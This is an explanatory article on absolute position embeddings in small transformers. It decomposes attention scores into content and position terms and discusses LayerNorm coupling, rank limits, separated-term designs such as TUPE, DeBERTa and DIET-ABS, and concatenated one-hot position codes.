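# Absolute position embeddings and how they come to dominate attention patterns in small transformers

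## What attention does and how a transformer is told where tokens are

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of tokens, usually pieces of text, into predictions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and nearly every large language model since then is based on it. Its central operation, attention, lets each position draw information from other positions. Attention alone ignores order, so most transformers receive position as an extra input. The oldest method is the absolute position embedding, a vector tied to a token's index in the sequence (1st, 2nd, 3rd) that enters the model together with the token's own vector.

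In small transformers, these position vectors can determine where attention goes almost regardless of what the tokens are. A researcher may therefore mistake a regular attention pattern for something the model has learned about its task, when the pattern reflects little more than the tokens' positions.

### Tokens, vectors and the residual stream

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words, or, in a toy task, single digits and symbols. A lookup table called the embedding gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector has 512 numbers in the base version of the 2017 model and 768 in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model. The model then keeps one vector for each position. Every layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back in, so at any depth each vector equals the original embedding plus the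 output of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

A layer usually has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at a position into a probability for every possible next token.

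Most models since GPT-2 also apply layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, just before each of these parts (the 2017 design applied it just after). For a vector $x$ whose entries have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it computes

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors that rescale and shift each entry. Elhage and colleagues leave LayerNorm out of their equations, because everything in it except the division by $\sigma$ folds into the neighbouring weights. The division still matters when a vector is the sum of a token part and a position part. Since $\sigma$ comes from the whole vector, a large position part generally leaves the token part smaller after normalisation.

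### One attention head on three tokens

Take the input "dog bites man", with one token per word. An attention head multiplies the vector $x_i$ at each position by three learned matrices, which yields a query $q_i = x_i W_Q$, a key $k_i = x_i W_K$ and a value $v_i = x_i W_V$. The attention score from position $i$ to position $j$, which many papers call a logit, is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

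with $d_h$ the number of entries in a query. Vaswani and colleagues divided by $\sqrt{d_h}$ because dot products of longer vectors tend to be larger, and they suspected that very large scores would leave training with almost no gradient to work on. A function called softmax then converts the scores from position $i$ into attention weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}.$$

The weights are positive and sum to 1. The head's result at position $i$ is the weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, and a fourth matrix maps it back into the residual stream.

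Suppose that $d_h = 4$ and that the query of "man" has dot products of 4, 2 and 0 with the keys of "dog", "bites" and "man". Dividing by $\sqrt{d_h} = 2$ gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output at "man" is the weighted sum of the three value vectors, with about two thirds of the weight on that of "dog".

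Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all three scores would not change the weights. A score that is higher than another by 1 gets about 2.7 times the weight, and one that is higher by 5 gets about 148 times the weight. Any component of the score that creates a gap of a few units therefore determines the weights almost by itself.

Models that generate text predict each token from the ones before it, so a position must not draw on later positions. The causal mask enforces this by replacing $s_{ij}$ with $-\infty$ wherever $j$ is greater than $i$, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. If "bites" has scores of 1 for "dog" and 0 for itself, the full table of weights looks like this:

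| From | to "dog" | to "bites" | to "man" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "bites" | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| "man" | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

This table of one head's weights on one input is called an attention pattern. A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so one sentence produces 144 patterns.

### Why attention alone ignores word order

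In the score formula, $i$ and $j$ only label vectors. Without the mask, the same head computes the same queries, keys and values for "man bites dog" as for "dog bites man". The weights between any two words are therefore also the same, and the head produces the same three output vectors in reverse order. The layer's output vector for "man" is the same whether the man bites or is bitten.

*Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) states the general result, permutation equivariance, as a theorem. If the rows of a matrix $X$ hold the token vectors and $P$ is a matrix that reorders them, then $\mathrm{Attn}(PX) = P\,\mathrm{Attn}(X)$. Reordering the inputs reorders the queries, keys and values in the same way, so the score matrix $S$ becomes $PSP^\top$. Softmax preserves this form because it acts on each row separately, and the $P^\top$ then cancels with the $P$ in the reordered values.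 Adding layers does not change this, because feed-forward networks and LayerNorm treat every position separately.

A model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position. Zuo and Guerzhoy (2024) point out in *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers* that without a mask or a position signal, shuffling the earlier tokens leaves that vector unchanged. On their test task, three-digit addition, such a model would have to give "123+456=" and "321+546=" the same answer.

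*Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) showed that the causal mask breaks the symmetry. In a one-layer model it does so only partly, because the last position still attends to all earlier tokens as an unordered collection, so swapping "dog" and "bites" doesn't change the output at "man". A second layer can pick up the order because the first layer's output at "bites" depends on whether "dog" came before it.

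### Ways of supplying order

Vaswani and colleagues solved the problem by addition. The vector that enters the first layer at position $i$ is $x_i = e_i + p_i$, the token's embedding plus a position vector. They filled $p_i$ with fixed sine and cosine values:

$$p_{i,2k} = \sin\!\left(\frac{i}{10000^{2k/d}}\right), \qquad p_{i,2k+1} = \cos\!\left(\frac{i}{10000^{2k/d}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of the vector. Each pair of entries behaves like the hand of a clock. The fastest hand completes a turn in about 6 positions and the slowest needs roughly 63,000. Moving a fixed number of places along the sequence rotates each hand by a fixed angle, whatever the starting point, and Vaswani and colleagues hoped that this would make relative positions easy to learn. The dot product of two such vectors depends only on the distance between the positions, as Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in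 Transformers*, derives in a survey of the field.

The other absolute method uses a table with one trainable vector per position. Vaswani and colleagues got nearly identical translation results from the two methods, but the learned table has less structure. Li notes that nothing in it ties neighbouring rows together and that it has no reliable vector for a position outside the training range. GPT-2's table covers only 1,024 positions.

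Either way, token and position share the same coordinates before the first layer, so every attention score contains a part that comes from position alone. Some designs avoid this mixing by concatenating the token and position vectors, which gives each its own coordinates.

Relative schemes leave the token vectors alone and act inside attention. ALiBi ("attention with linear biases") subtracts a penalty $m_h|i-j|$ from each score, with a different slope $m_h$ for each head, so that distant tokens start at a disadvantage. Rotary position embeddings, or RoPE, rotate each query and each key by angles proportional to its index. In the dot product the two rotations partly cancel and leave

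$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top R_{j-i}\, k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

where the rotation $R_{j-i}$ depends only on the distance between the tokens. Neither scheme adds a position vector to the residual stream.

A causal model can also work without an explicit position signal. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on a large text collection. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error on which lower is better, was 13.10 with no position signal and 13.05 with learned embeddings. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal vectors, to predict each token's index. In the model with no position signal, the probe found almost no trace of position at the first layer, but by the middle layers it did about as well as in the model with learned embeddings.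 Shuffling the preceding tokens raised the loss from about 4 to about 11, which shows that the model's predictions depended on token order. The researchers conjecture that the causal mask lets the model count how many tokens come before each position. Consistent with this, models without a causal mask, which fill in blanks using context from both sides, had a perplexity of 147.18 with no position signal and 4.06 with learned embeddings.

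Absolute embeddings were standard in the first well-known models. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) lists BERT (Google's 2018 text encoder), GPT-2 and the image model ViT as examples. GPT-3 and OPT, a family of language models that Meta released in 2022, also use them, as do many of the toy models that researchers train from scratch, including Zuo and Guerzhoy's six-layer adding network. Most current large language models use rotary embeddings instead. Li's list of published designs to August 2026 includes the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families in this group, with Kimi K3 as an exception that has no explicit encoding. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, describes recent models that compromise by using rotary embeddings in only some layers. Not every company discloses its choice, and GPT-4's is unknown. Results about absolute embeddings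 therefore apply directly to older and smaller models, but only by analogy to today's largest ones.

### Small models and the pull of attention patterns

A small transformer here means either a model of one to a few layers trained on a narrow task or a small language model such as GPT-2 small. Much of the work in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a trained network computes, uses such models. GPT-3 has 96 layers, while Elhage and colleagues used at most two and left out the feed-forward networks, which allowed them to multiply out the weights and write the model's output as a sum of separate paths. With a toy task, the researcher often knows a correct algorithm in advance and can check whether the network has learned it. Researchers hope that the parts they find in small models recur in large ones, and some do. Elhage and colleagues report that large models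 contain many heads of the kinds they first analyzed in toy models.

Attention patterns are the most tempting evidence in this work because they require no extra computation, are already proportions, and often look like an explanation when plotted as a heat map. Vaswani and colleagues remarked in 2017 that many of their model's heads seemed to follow the syntax and meaning of the sentence. Elhage and colleagues are more cautious, because the weights show where information comes from but the value vectors determine what that information is. A head that finds no match also often attends to a default token whose value vector is close to zero.

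In the table for "dog bites man", "man" gives 0.67 of its attention to "dog". This weight is also hard to interpret, because the head could be picking out the subject of the verb or position 1, and either would produce the same pattern.

Attention is positional when its weights depend on the positions of the two tokens and hardly on their content, meaning everything in their representations that depends on which tokens are present rather than on their index. Attention is content-driven, which some papers call semantic or symbolic, when its weights follow the same tokens as they move. If the input changes from "dog bites man" to "yesterday dog bites man", a head tied to position 1 would switch from "dog" to "yesterday", while a content-driven head would follow "dog" to position 2. Real heads can do some of both, so the distinction is one of degree.

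A previous-token head attends mainly to the token just before the current one, whatever that token is, which makes it one of the plainest examples of positional attention. Elhage and colleagues found a small number of mainly positional heads in their one-layer language models, including one that attends to either the present token or the previous one. Those models supplied absolute position vectors only to the queries and keys. If the vectors are sinusoidal, or become so in training, the head's query and key weights can rotate them by one step, so that the query at position $i$ matches the key at position $i-1$.

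An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text and "Ada" appears again later, the head attends to "Lovelace" and raises its probability as the next token. In the two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied, this takes two heads in sequence. A previous-token head in the first layer writes information about each token into the position after it, so the vector at "Lovelace" also contains information about "Ada". The induction head's query at the second "Ada" matches that information. The mechanism worked even on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help. The induction head attends by content, but in these models it can find its target only because the head in the layer below attends by position.

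## How position vectors turn into fixed attention weights

With absolute position embeddings, every attention score in the first layer comes from multiplying two sums, each of a token vector and a position vector. Expanding this product shows which part of the score comes from position, and softmax then determines whether that part outweighs the rest.

### Expanding the attention score

In the first layer, the token's embedding $e_i$ is all the content in $x_i = e_i + p_i$, because no information has yet moved between positions. Without LayerNorm and bias vectors, which come in below, the score from position $i$ to position $j$ is

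$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \frac{x_i M x_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}.$$

The matrix $M = W_Q W_K^\top$ is the head's query-key matrix, which turns two token vectors into one score. Substituting the two sums gives four terms:

$$\sqrt{d_h}\,s_{ij} = \underbrace{e_i M e_j^\top}_{\text{content-content}} + \underbrace{e_i M p_j^\top}_{\text{content-position}} + \underbrace{p_i M e_j^\top}_{\text{position-content}} + \underbrace{p_i M p_j^\top}_{\text{position-position}}.$$

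Ke, He and Liu (2020) wrote out this expansion for BERT in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*. In "dog bites man", the score from "man" to "dog" is the sum of four terms. The content-content term depends on the two words, not on where they stand. The content-position term pairs "man" with position 1, whatever word is there, and the position-content term pairs position 3 with "dog". The position-position term pairs position 3 with position 1, so it has the same value for every three-word sentence. A researcher can compute this last term for all pairs of positions from the weights alone.

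Many models, GPT-2 among them, also add learned bias vectors $b_Q$ and $b_K$ to the queries and keys. The dot product of query and key then becomes

$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i M x_j^\top + b_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top + x_i W_Q b_K^\top + b_Q b_K^\top.$$

Neither of the terms with $b_K$ contains $j$, so for a given position $i$ they add the same number to every score. Softmax weights depend only on differences between scores, so the key bias has no effect. *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) and *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) both derive this result, and *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts key biases among the parameters a designer never needs to include.

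The query bias does have an effect, because $b_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top$ changes with the attended position. It splits into a content part and a position part, which brings the total to six terms. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, use this six-term form to study GPT-2:

| Term | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| $e_i M e_j^\top$ | current token and attended token |
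| $e_i M p_j^\top$ | current token and attended position |
| $p_i M e_j^\top$ | current position and attended token |
| $p_i M p_j^\top$ | current position and attended position |
| $b_Q W_K^\top e_j^\top$ | attended token only |
| $b_Q W_K^\top p_j^\top$ | attended position only |

The last term gives each position a fixed score that is the same for every query position. Combined with the causal mask, this term can produce attention to recent tokens. If it rises steadily with $j$, the current position always has the highest score among those the mask leaves open, followed by the one before it. Kamoda and colleagues found such a rising term in GPT-2.

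They also point out that newer models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2 have no such biases. The effect is still possible without them, because a constant direction in the input vectors can reproduce a bias, as Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024) note in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*. For instance, if all position vectors share a component $c$, then $c M p_j^\top$ is again a score that depends only on the attended position.

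### From a sum of scores to a product of factors

For any one query, the six terms fall into two groups, those that contain $p_j$ and those that contain $e_j$. Adding up each group gives a positional score and a content score:

$$\pi_{ij} = \frac{q_i W_K^\top p_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad c_{ij} = \frac{q_i W_K^\top e_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}.$$

Softmax exponentiates their sum, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

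$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\pi_{ij}}\, e^{c_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{\pi_{il}}\, e^{c_{il}}}.$$

Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, rescales the positional factors so that they sum to 1 and calls the result the positional kernel:

$$K_{ij} = \frac{e^{\pi_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{\pi_{il}}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{K_{ij}\, e^{c_{ij}}}{\sum_l K_{il}\, e^{c_{il}}}.$$

If all the tokens were identical, the content factors would cancel and the attention weights would equal the kernel. Real tokens differ, so their content factors reweight the kernel, but a position where the kernel is close to zero gets noticeable attention only if its content factor is very large.

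The kernel can still change with the current token, because the positional score includes the content-position term $e_i M p_j^\top$. Gibson found only a weak dependence on the current token in the first layer of GPT-2 small. The factorisation also depends on the position scheme. With ALiBi, the softmax of the distance penalty gives the kernel directly. With rotary embeddings there may be no such kernel, because the ratio of attention between two tokens can change with their positions, even for a fixed query. Gibson's example is a head that prefers one token at even positions and another at odd positions.

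Attention weights depend only on differences between scores, so the average size of a term does not affect them. Suppose three positions have content scores of 40, 40 and 41 and positional scores of 0, 0 and 4. The content scores are at least ten times as large, but they favour position 3 by only 1, while the positional scores favour it by 4. A term's influence depends on its spread, which is the difference between its highest and lowest score across the attended positions, so comparing average magnitudes can give the wrong answer about which term controls a head.

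The spread also gives a guarantee. If the content scores differ by at most $\Delta$, a position with kernel weight $K$ receives an attention weight $a$ in the range

$$\frac{K}{K + (1-K)e^{\Delta}} \;\le\; a \;\le\; \frac{K}{K + (1-K)e^{-\Delta}}.$$

The lower end occurs when the token at that position has the lowest content score and all the others have the highest. If $\Delta$ is small, the range is narrow and the head attends in nearly the same way to every input. The same formula holds for a flat kernel. A head with a flat kernel and almost no spread in its content scores takes a plain average over all the tokens it can attend to. This is also positional attention, though it produces no bright spot in a heat map.

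### An example with three positions

Suppose a head attends to three positions with positional scores of 0, 0 and 4, and content scores between −1 and 1. If the tokens are identical, the weights depend only on the positional scores (the kernel). Since $e^4$ is about 54.6, position 3 gets 54.6/56.6, or 0.965. The tokens least favourable to position 3 give it a content score of −1 and the others 1, so the totals are 1, 1 and 3, and position 3 still gets 0.79. With the most favourable tokens, the totals are −1, −1 and 5, and it gets 0.995.

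If the positional scores are instead 0, 0 and 1, and the possible content scores stay the same, the attention weight on position 3 can be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.91. Some combinations of tokens can move most of the attention to position 1.

| Content scores | Weights with positional scores 0, 0, 4 | Weights with positional scores 0, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| equal | 0.02, 0.02, 0.96 | 0.21, 0.21, 0.58 |
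| −1, −1, 1 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.91 |
| 1, 1, −1 | 0.11, 0.11, 0.79 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 |
| 1, −1, −1 | 0.12, 0.02, 0.87 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 |

The content scores in the two columns are the same, so the head distinguishes between tokens equally well in both, but in the middle column this ability has little effect on the attention weights. Heat maps for hundreds of different inputs would all have a bright third column, and position 1 could never receive a weight above 0.12.

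A gap of 4 is enough here because position 3 has only two competitors. Among 1,000 positions, one that scored 4 higher than all the others would get only about 0.05 of the attention, even with identical tokens. The gap would have to be about 10 to guarantee it 0.79 against the same range of content scores. Toy tasks often have sequences of a few dozen tokens or fewer, so modest differences between position vectors can fix the attention pattern.

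### How LayerNorm couples position and content

The separation is exact only without LayerNorm. Its division by the standard deviation, the one step that does not fold into the weights and biases, gives the head

$$\hat{x}_j = \frac{e_j + p_j}{\sigma_j},$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the sum $e_j + p_j$. In the expansion by Kamoda and colleagues, the four terms without a bias are divided by $\sigma_i\sigma_j$ and the two bias terms by $\sigma_j$.

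The divisor $\sigma_i$ is the same for all attended positions, and it scales the four terms together relative to the two bias terms. The divisor $\sigma_j$ is more troublesome because it depends on the attended token, so two different tokens at position 3 generally produce different positional scores even though the position vector is the same.

Variation in $\sigma_j$ has little effect when the positional scores are 0, 0 and 4. If the token at position 3 raises $\sigma_j$ by 20%, the score of 4 falls to 3.33, and with equal content scores the weight falls from 0.965 to 0.93. The effect is much larger when the scores share a large offset. Without LayerNorm, positional scores of 100, 100 and 104 give the same weights as 0, 0 and 4. With LayerNorm, if the same token raises $\sigma_j$ by 20% at position 3 only, 104 falls to 86.7 and the position loses almost all its attention. Softmax would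 otherwise cancel the average size of a term, but that size can affect the weights when $\sigma_j$ varies from token to token.

Gibson ran into this problem when separating position from content in GPT-2 small. At a fixed position, the length of $e_j + p_j$ varies by about 20% in either direction depending on the token. Gibson therefore subtracts the current position's vector from each attended position's vector before applying an approximate divisor, so the divisor's error affects only the difference between them. For the six heads studied, the resulting patterns typically place about 5% of the attention differently from the true patterns.

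Menary and colleagues worked out that the coupling disappears only if the parts of the vector that a head needs to tell apart are at right angles to each other and each part has a constant length. The length of the sum is then constant too, so the divisor carries no information. The architecture doesn't enforce this arrangement, so training has to produce it. In small models trained on addition, they found that the lengths of the embedding vectors mostly stayed within 20% of their typical value. When they changed the lengths by up to about 10%, heads that concentrated on one token switched to another in about 1% of cases.

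Position vectors can also affect attention scores on their own by changing the divisor. Kamoda and colleagues report that GPT-2's vector for the first position has an exceptionally high variance, which makes the divisor larger there. When the undivided score for that position is negative, the larger divisor brings it closer to zero, which raises it above the scores of other positions. The researchers interpret this as a switch that applies only to the first position.

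### How many positional patterns fit in one head

The position-position terms of a head form a table with one row and one column for each position. If the rows of $P$ are the position vectors, the table is $P M P^\top$. Its rank, the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums give all the others, cannot exceed the number of columns in $W_Q$, which is the head dimension $d_h$. In GPT-2 small, $d_h$ is 64, while the table has 1,024 rows.

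Sinusoidal vectors show how far a small rank can go. Each clock hand with frequency $\omega$ occupies two coordinates, and a query-key matrix that turns it by one step produces the score

$$\cos\big(\omega(i - 1 - j)\big),$$

which is highest at the previous token, where $j = i-1$. This table has rank 2. On its own the fastest hand would give another peak about six positions earlier, but slower hands lower that peak, and a head of dimension 64 has room for 32 of them. Attention to the previous token therefore fits comfortably within the limit.

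The limit applies to scores, and softmax can turn a low-rank score table into attention weights of much higher rank. If ten positions are spaced evenly around a circle and the score is 21 times the cosine of the angle between two of them, each position gives about 0.96 of its attention to a single position, although the score table still has rank 2. With 1,000 positions, the multiplier would have to be about 200,000 to get the same concentration, so in practice long sequences need more dimensions. A low-rank head cannot store an arbitrary table with an unrelated set of preferences for each of 1,024 positions.

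*Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) identified this restriction for attention in general and proposed making the head dimension as large as the sequence length. The restriction still matters for matching content. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) reports that transformers fail at in-context regression (inferring a numerical rule from examples in the input) unless the head dimension is nearly as large as the data dimension.

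Absolute embeddings have a further drawback, because content and position share the same rank limit. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Simple and Effective Positional Encoding for Transformers* that when position vectors are added to the input, the score matrix has rank at most $d_h$. Dimensions that a head uses for a positional table are therefore unavailable for comparing tokens. A model with separate coordinates for position has the same limit if it uses a single query-key matrix, though it can set the content and position blocks separately.

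The limit set by the head dimension mostly doesn't affect small transformers on short tasks. If a task has 12 positions and the head dimension is 64, any 12-by-12 table of scores is possible, provided the position vectors are linearly independent. A head can therefore learn a separate attention pattern for each position, including an irregular one that no rule based on distance would produce.

### How position reaches later layers

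Position vectors enter the model once, but the residual stream carries them to every later layer. After the first attention layer, leaving aside normalisation and biases, the vector at position $i$ is

$$x_i' = e_i + p_i + \sum_h \sum_j a^h_{ij}\,(e_j + p_j)\,W_V^h W_O^h,$$

where $h$ runs over the heads and $W_O^h$ maps each head's output back into the stream. The original $p_i$ is still present, so a head in the second layer can form positional scores from it in the same way as a head in the first.

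The heads also move position vectors between positions. A previous-token head with nearly all its weight on position $i-1$ writes a transformed copy of $p_{i-1}$ into position $i$. More generally, if a head's weights are the same for every input, then the sum $\sum_j a_{ij} p_j$ is also the same for every input, and it acts as an additional position vector that the layers above can use for their own positional attention.

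In later layers, the position and content parts no longer come from separate embedding tables, but they can still be estimated by averaging the vector at each position over many inputs. The average is the position part, the remainder is the content part, and the four-term expansion applies to them as before. Content now has a wider meaning, since the vector at "man" may include information about "dog" and "bites".

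Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, average attention over positions to find how much each type of token attends to each other type across a large collection of text. This average accounts for much of how a token's mean representation changes from layer to layer. It predicts some things poorly, including positional computation, since a head that always attends one step back has no stable preference for any word.

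### Designs that separate the terms on purpose

In 2020 and 2021, three groups used this expansion to redesign BERT-style models. They disagreed about which terms to keep and about why adding the position vectors at the input was a disadvantage.

Ke and colleagues had two objections to the standard form. One query-key matrix has to serve both words and positions, which are very different things, and the cross terms relate words to absolute positions, although a given word can turn up almost anywhere in a text. When they plotted the four terms for a trained BERT, the two cross terms looked uniform, while the content-content and position-position terms had visible structure. Their design, TUPE (Transformer with Untied Positional Encoding), drops the cross terms and gives positions their own matrices $U_Q$ and $U_K$:

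$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top + p_i U_Q U_K^\top p_j^\top}{\sqrt{2d_h}}.$$

The positional part is the same in every layer, so the model computes it once. TUPE also treats BERT's special opening symbol separately. That symbol gathers information about the whole sentence, and a learned preference for nearby positions would tie it to the first few words. The researchers tested these changes one at a time on GLUE, a set of English language-understanding tasks:

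| Version | Matrices for words and positions | Cross terms | Opening symbol | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with absolute embeddings | shared | kept | like other positions | 82.96 |
| Separate matrices | separate | kept | like other positions | 83.64 |
| Cross terms removed | separate | removed | like other positions | 83.81 |
| TUPE | separate | removed | treated separately | 84.47 |

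Removing the cross terms did no harm, but the gain of 0.17 is too small to show that it helped. The larger gain, from 82.96 to 83.64, can't be attributed to separate matrices alone, because that version also supplies the position vectors again in every layer. With the positional part separated, Ke and colleagues could plot it without any input text. The 12 heads had learned five patterns from random starting values: attending to the whole sequence, a broad region, close neighbours, preceding positions and following positions.

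He, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *DeBERTa*, made nearly the opposite choice, keeping the cross terms and dropping the position-position term. Their model uses relative positions, so a position-position term would depend only on the distance between two tokens, and they judged that this would add little. The cross terms let the effect of distance depend on the word. Their example is "deep" and "learning", which are much more closely connected when they are side by side than when they are in different sentences. On RACE, a reading comprehension test, the full base model scored 71.7%, and removing either cross term reduced this to between 69.3% and 69.6%. The model adds absolute positions only after the last transformer layer, just before it predicts hidden words. Removing them reduced the score to 70.3%.

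Ke and colleagues point out that the two results on cross terms are compatible, because TUPE's result is about absolute positions and DeBERTa's is about relative ones. The distance between two words can matter a great deal for their relationship even when it makes no difference whether a word is the 40th or the 41st in the text.

Chen and colleagues doubted that cross terms were the problem at all. Some relative schemes that perform well contain them too. They blamed the rank limit, and their design, DIET-ABS, adds a separate table of absolute positions to the scores of each head:

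$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}} + (P_Q P_K^\top)_{ij}.$$

The matrices $P_Q$ and $P_K$ have $d_p$ columns, so the designer can choose the rank of the positional table independently of the head dimension. On XTREME, a multilingual set of tasks, the average score was 55.3 with embeddings added at the input and 58.9 with the best version of DIET-ABS. On GLUE the difference was much smaller, 84.8 against 85.3.

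Their own tests only partly support the rank explanation. With $d_p = 64$ and the same tables in every layer, moving position from the input to the attention scores already raised the XTREME average to 57.9. Doubling the rank to 128 helped a little more, but at 512 the average fell to 57.5. Most of the benefit seems to come from giving each head its own positional table, and only some from increasing the table's rank.

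When Chen and colleagues put position vectors back at the input of a DIET-ABS model, the vectors became nearly identical during training, so they carried almost no information. Each head already had its own position table, and the model had little other use for the vectors. Although the heads could have learned any preference for absolute positions, their tables mostly contained relative patterns, which shift along with the current position, plus a special pattern for the opening symbol.

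Separate positional terms have since become common. *FlashBias* (2025) lists the image model Swin Transformer and the protein-structure model AlphaFold among the systems that add a table of prior weights to their attention scores. *HELM-BERT* (2025) adopts DeBERTa's three terms for ring-shaped and cross-linked peptides, in which chemical bonds can join distant parts of the written sequence. *Parabolic Positional Encoding* (2026), a design for vision models, defines attention weights as a positional factor times a content factor, so its designers could measure which factor dominates in each head. In an image classifier, a few heads were clearly positional and at least one was driven strongly by content. These specialised heads were concentrated in the first five layers.

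## Position codes kept separate from content by concatenation

Toy models often concatenate the token vector and the position vector, so that some coordinates hold only content and the rest hold only position. Each of the four terms in a first-layer attention score then has its own block of the query-key matrix, and a researcher can read the positional block directly from the weights.

### The position block as a lookup table

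Write the input at position $i$ as $x_i = (e_i \mid p_i)$, with the content $e_i$ first and the position code $p_i$ after it. The query-key matrix then splits into four blocks:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} M_{cc} & M_{cp} \\ M_{pc} & M_{pp} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \sqrt{d_h}\,s_{ij} = e_i M_{cc} e_j^\top + e_i M_{cp} p_j^\top + p_i M_{pc} e_j^\top + p_i M_{pp} p_j^\top.$$

Training can therefore change $M_{pp}$ and leave $M_{cc}$ as it is, which is generally not possible when the model adds the two vectors.

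The simplest position code is one-hot, which means a 1 in the coordinate for that position and 0 in all the others. With four positions, $p_2$ is $(0, 1, 0, 0)$. Multiplying $M_{pp}$ by $p_i$ on the left selects row $i$, and multiplying by $p_j^\top$ on the right selects column $j$, so

$$p_i M_{pp} p_j^\top = (M_{pp})_{ij}.$$

The position-position block is therefore a lookup table that is the same for every input. Its entry $(i, j)$, divided by $\sqrt{d_h}$, is the positional part of the score from position $i$ to position $j$. If the other three blocks are zero, the positional part is the whole score.

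A previous-token head for four positions needs large entries just below the diagonal. Suppose they equal 4 after the division:

$$\frac{M_{pp}}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 4 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Applying the causal mask and softmax to this table gives the attention weights. In row 3, the previous token's score is 4 higher than each of the other two unmasked scores, as in the earlier three-position example, so its weight is again 0.965.

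| From position | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.965 | 0.018 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.948 | 0.017 |

These weights are the same for any four tokens. Position 1 attends to itself because nothing comes before it. The weight on the previous token falls as attention is spread over more positions, and is 0.77 at position 17.

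One-hot codes make positions 3 and 4 no more alike than positions 3 and 40, so the rows of the table are independent and training has to learn each of the three 4s separately. The table can hold an irregular pattern as easily as a regular one. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) trained two-layer models on sequences in which each token depended on at most one earlier position, fixed in advance. In the first layer, only the position-position block grew, and it became a table of those dependencies.

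### Concatenation as a special case of addition

Padding both parts with zeros turns concatenation into a sum:

$$(e_i \mid p_i) = (e_i \mid 0) + (0 \mid p_i).$$

Concatenation is thus equivalent to adding token and position vectors that lie in orthogonal subspaces. An ordinary transformer could learn this arrangement, and GPT-2 comes close to it. GPT-2 could not give every token and position its own one-hot code, because its 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions would need over 51,000 coordinates and its vectors have only 768. One-hot codes are practical for a toy task with a few dozen tokens.

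The same analysis can be done with added embeddings. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer with added embeddings for 32 tokens and 32 positions. They multiplied the first layer's query-key matrix by the embedding tables on both sides. The product had the same four blocks, and a line just below the diagonal dominated the position-position block.

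Concatenation makes this step unnecessary and allows cleaner interventions. Setting $M_{pp}$ to zero removes the position-position scores without changing the comparison of tokens. Setting the position coordinates of the input to zero removes every positional term. With added vectors, zeroing a coordinate would usually remove some position information and some content information. The separation is exact only if the model has no LayerNorm or normalises the two parts separately, because a shared divisor would make each part depend on the other.

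Some models concatenate the content and position vectors and then project the result back to the original width. *Fusion Matters* (2026) writes this as $W[e; p]$, which multiplies out to $W_e e + W_p p$. This is still addition, with two extra learned matrices, and content and position stay separate only if training happens to keep them separate.

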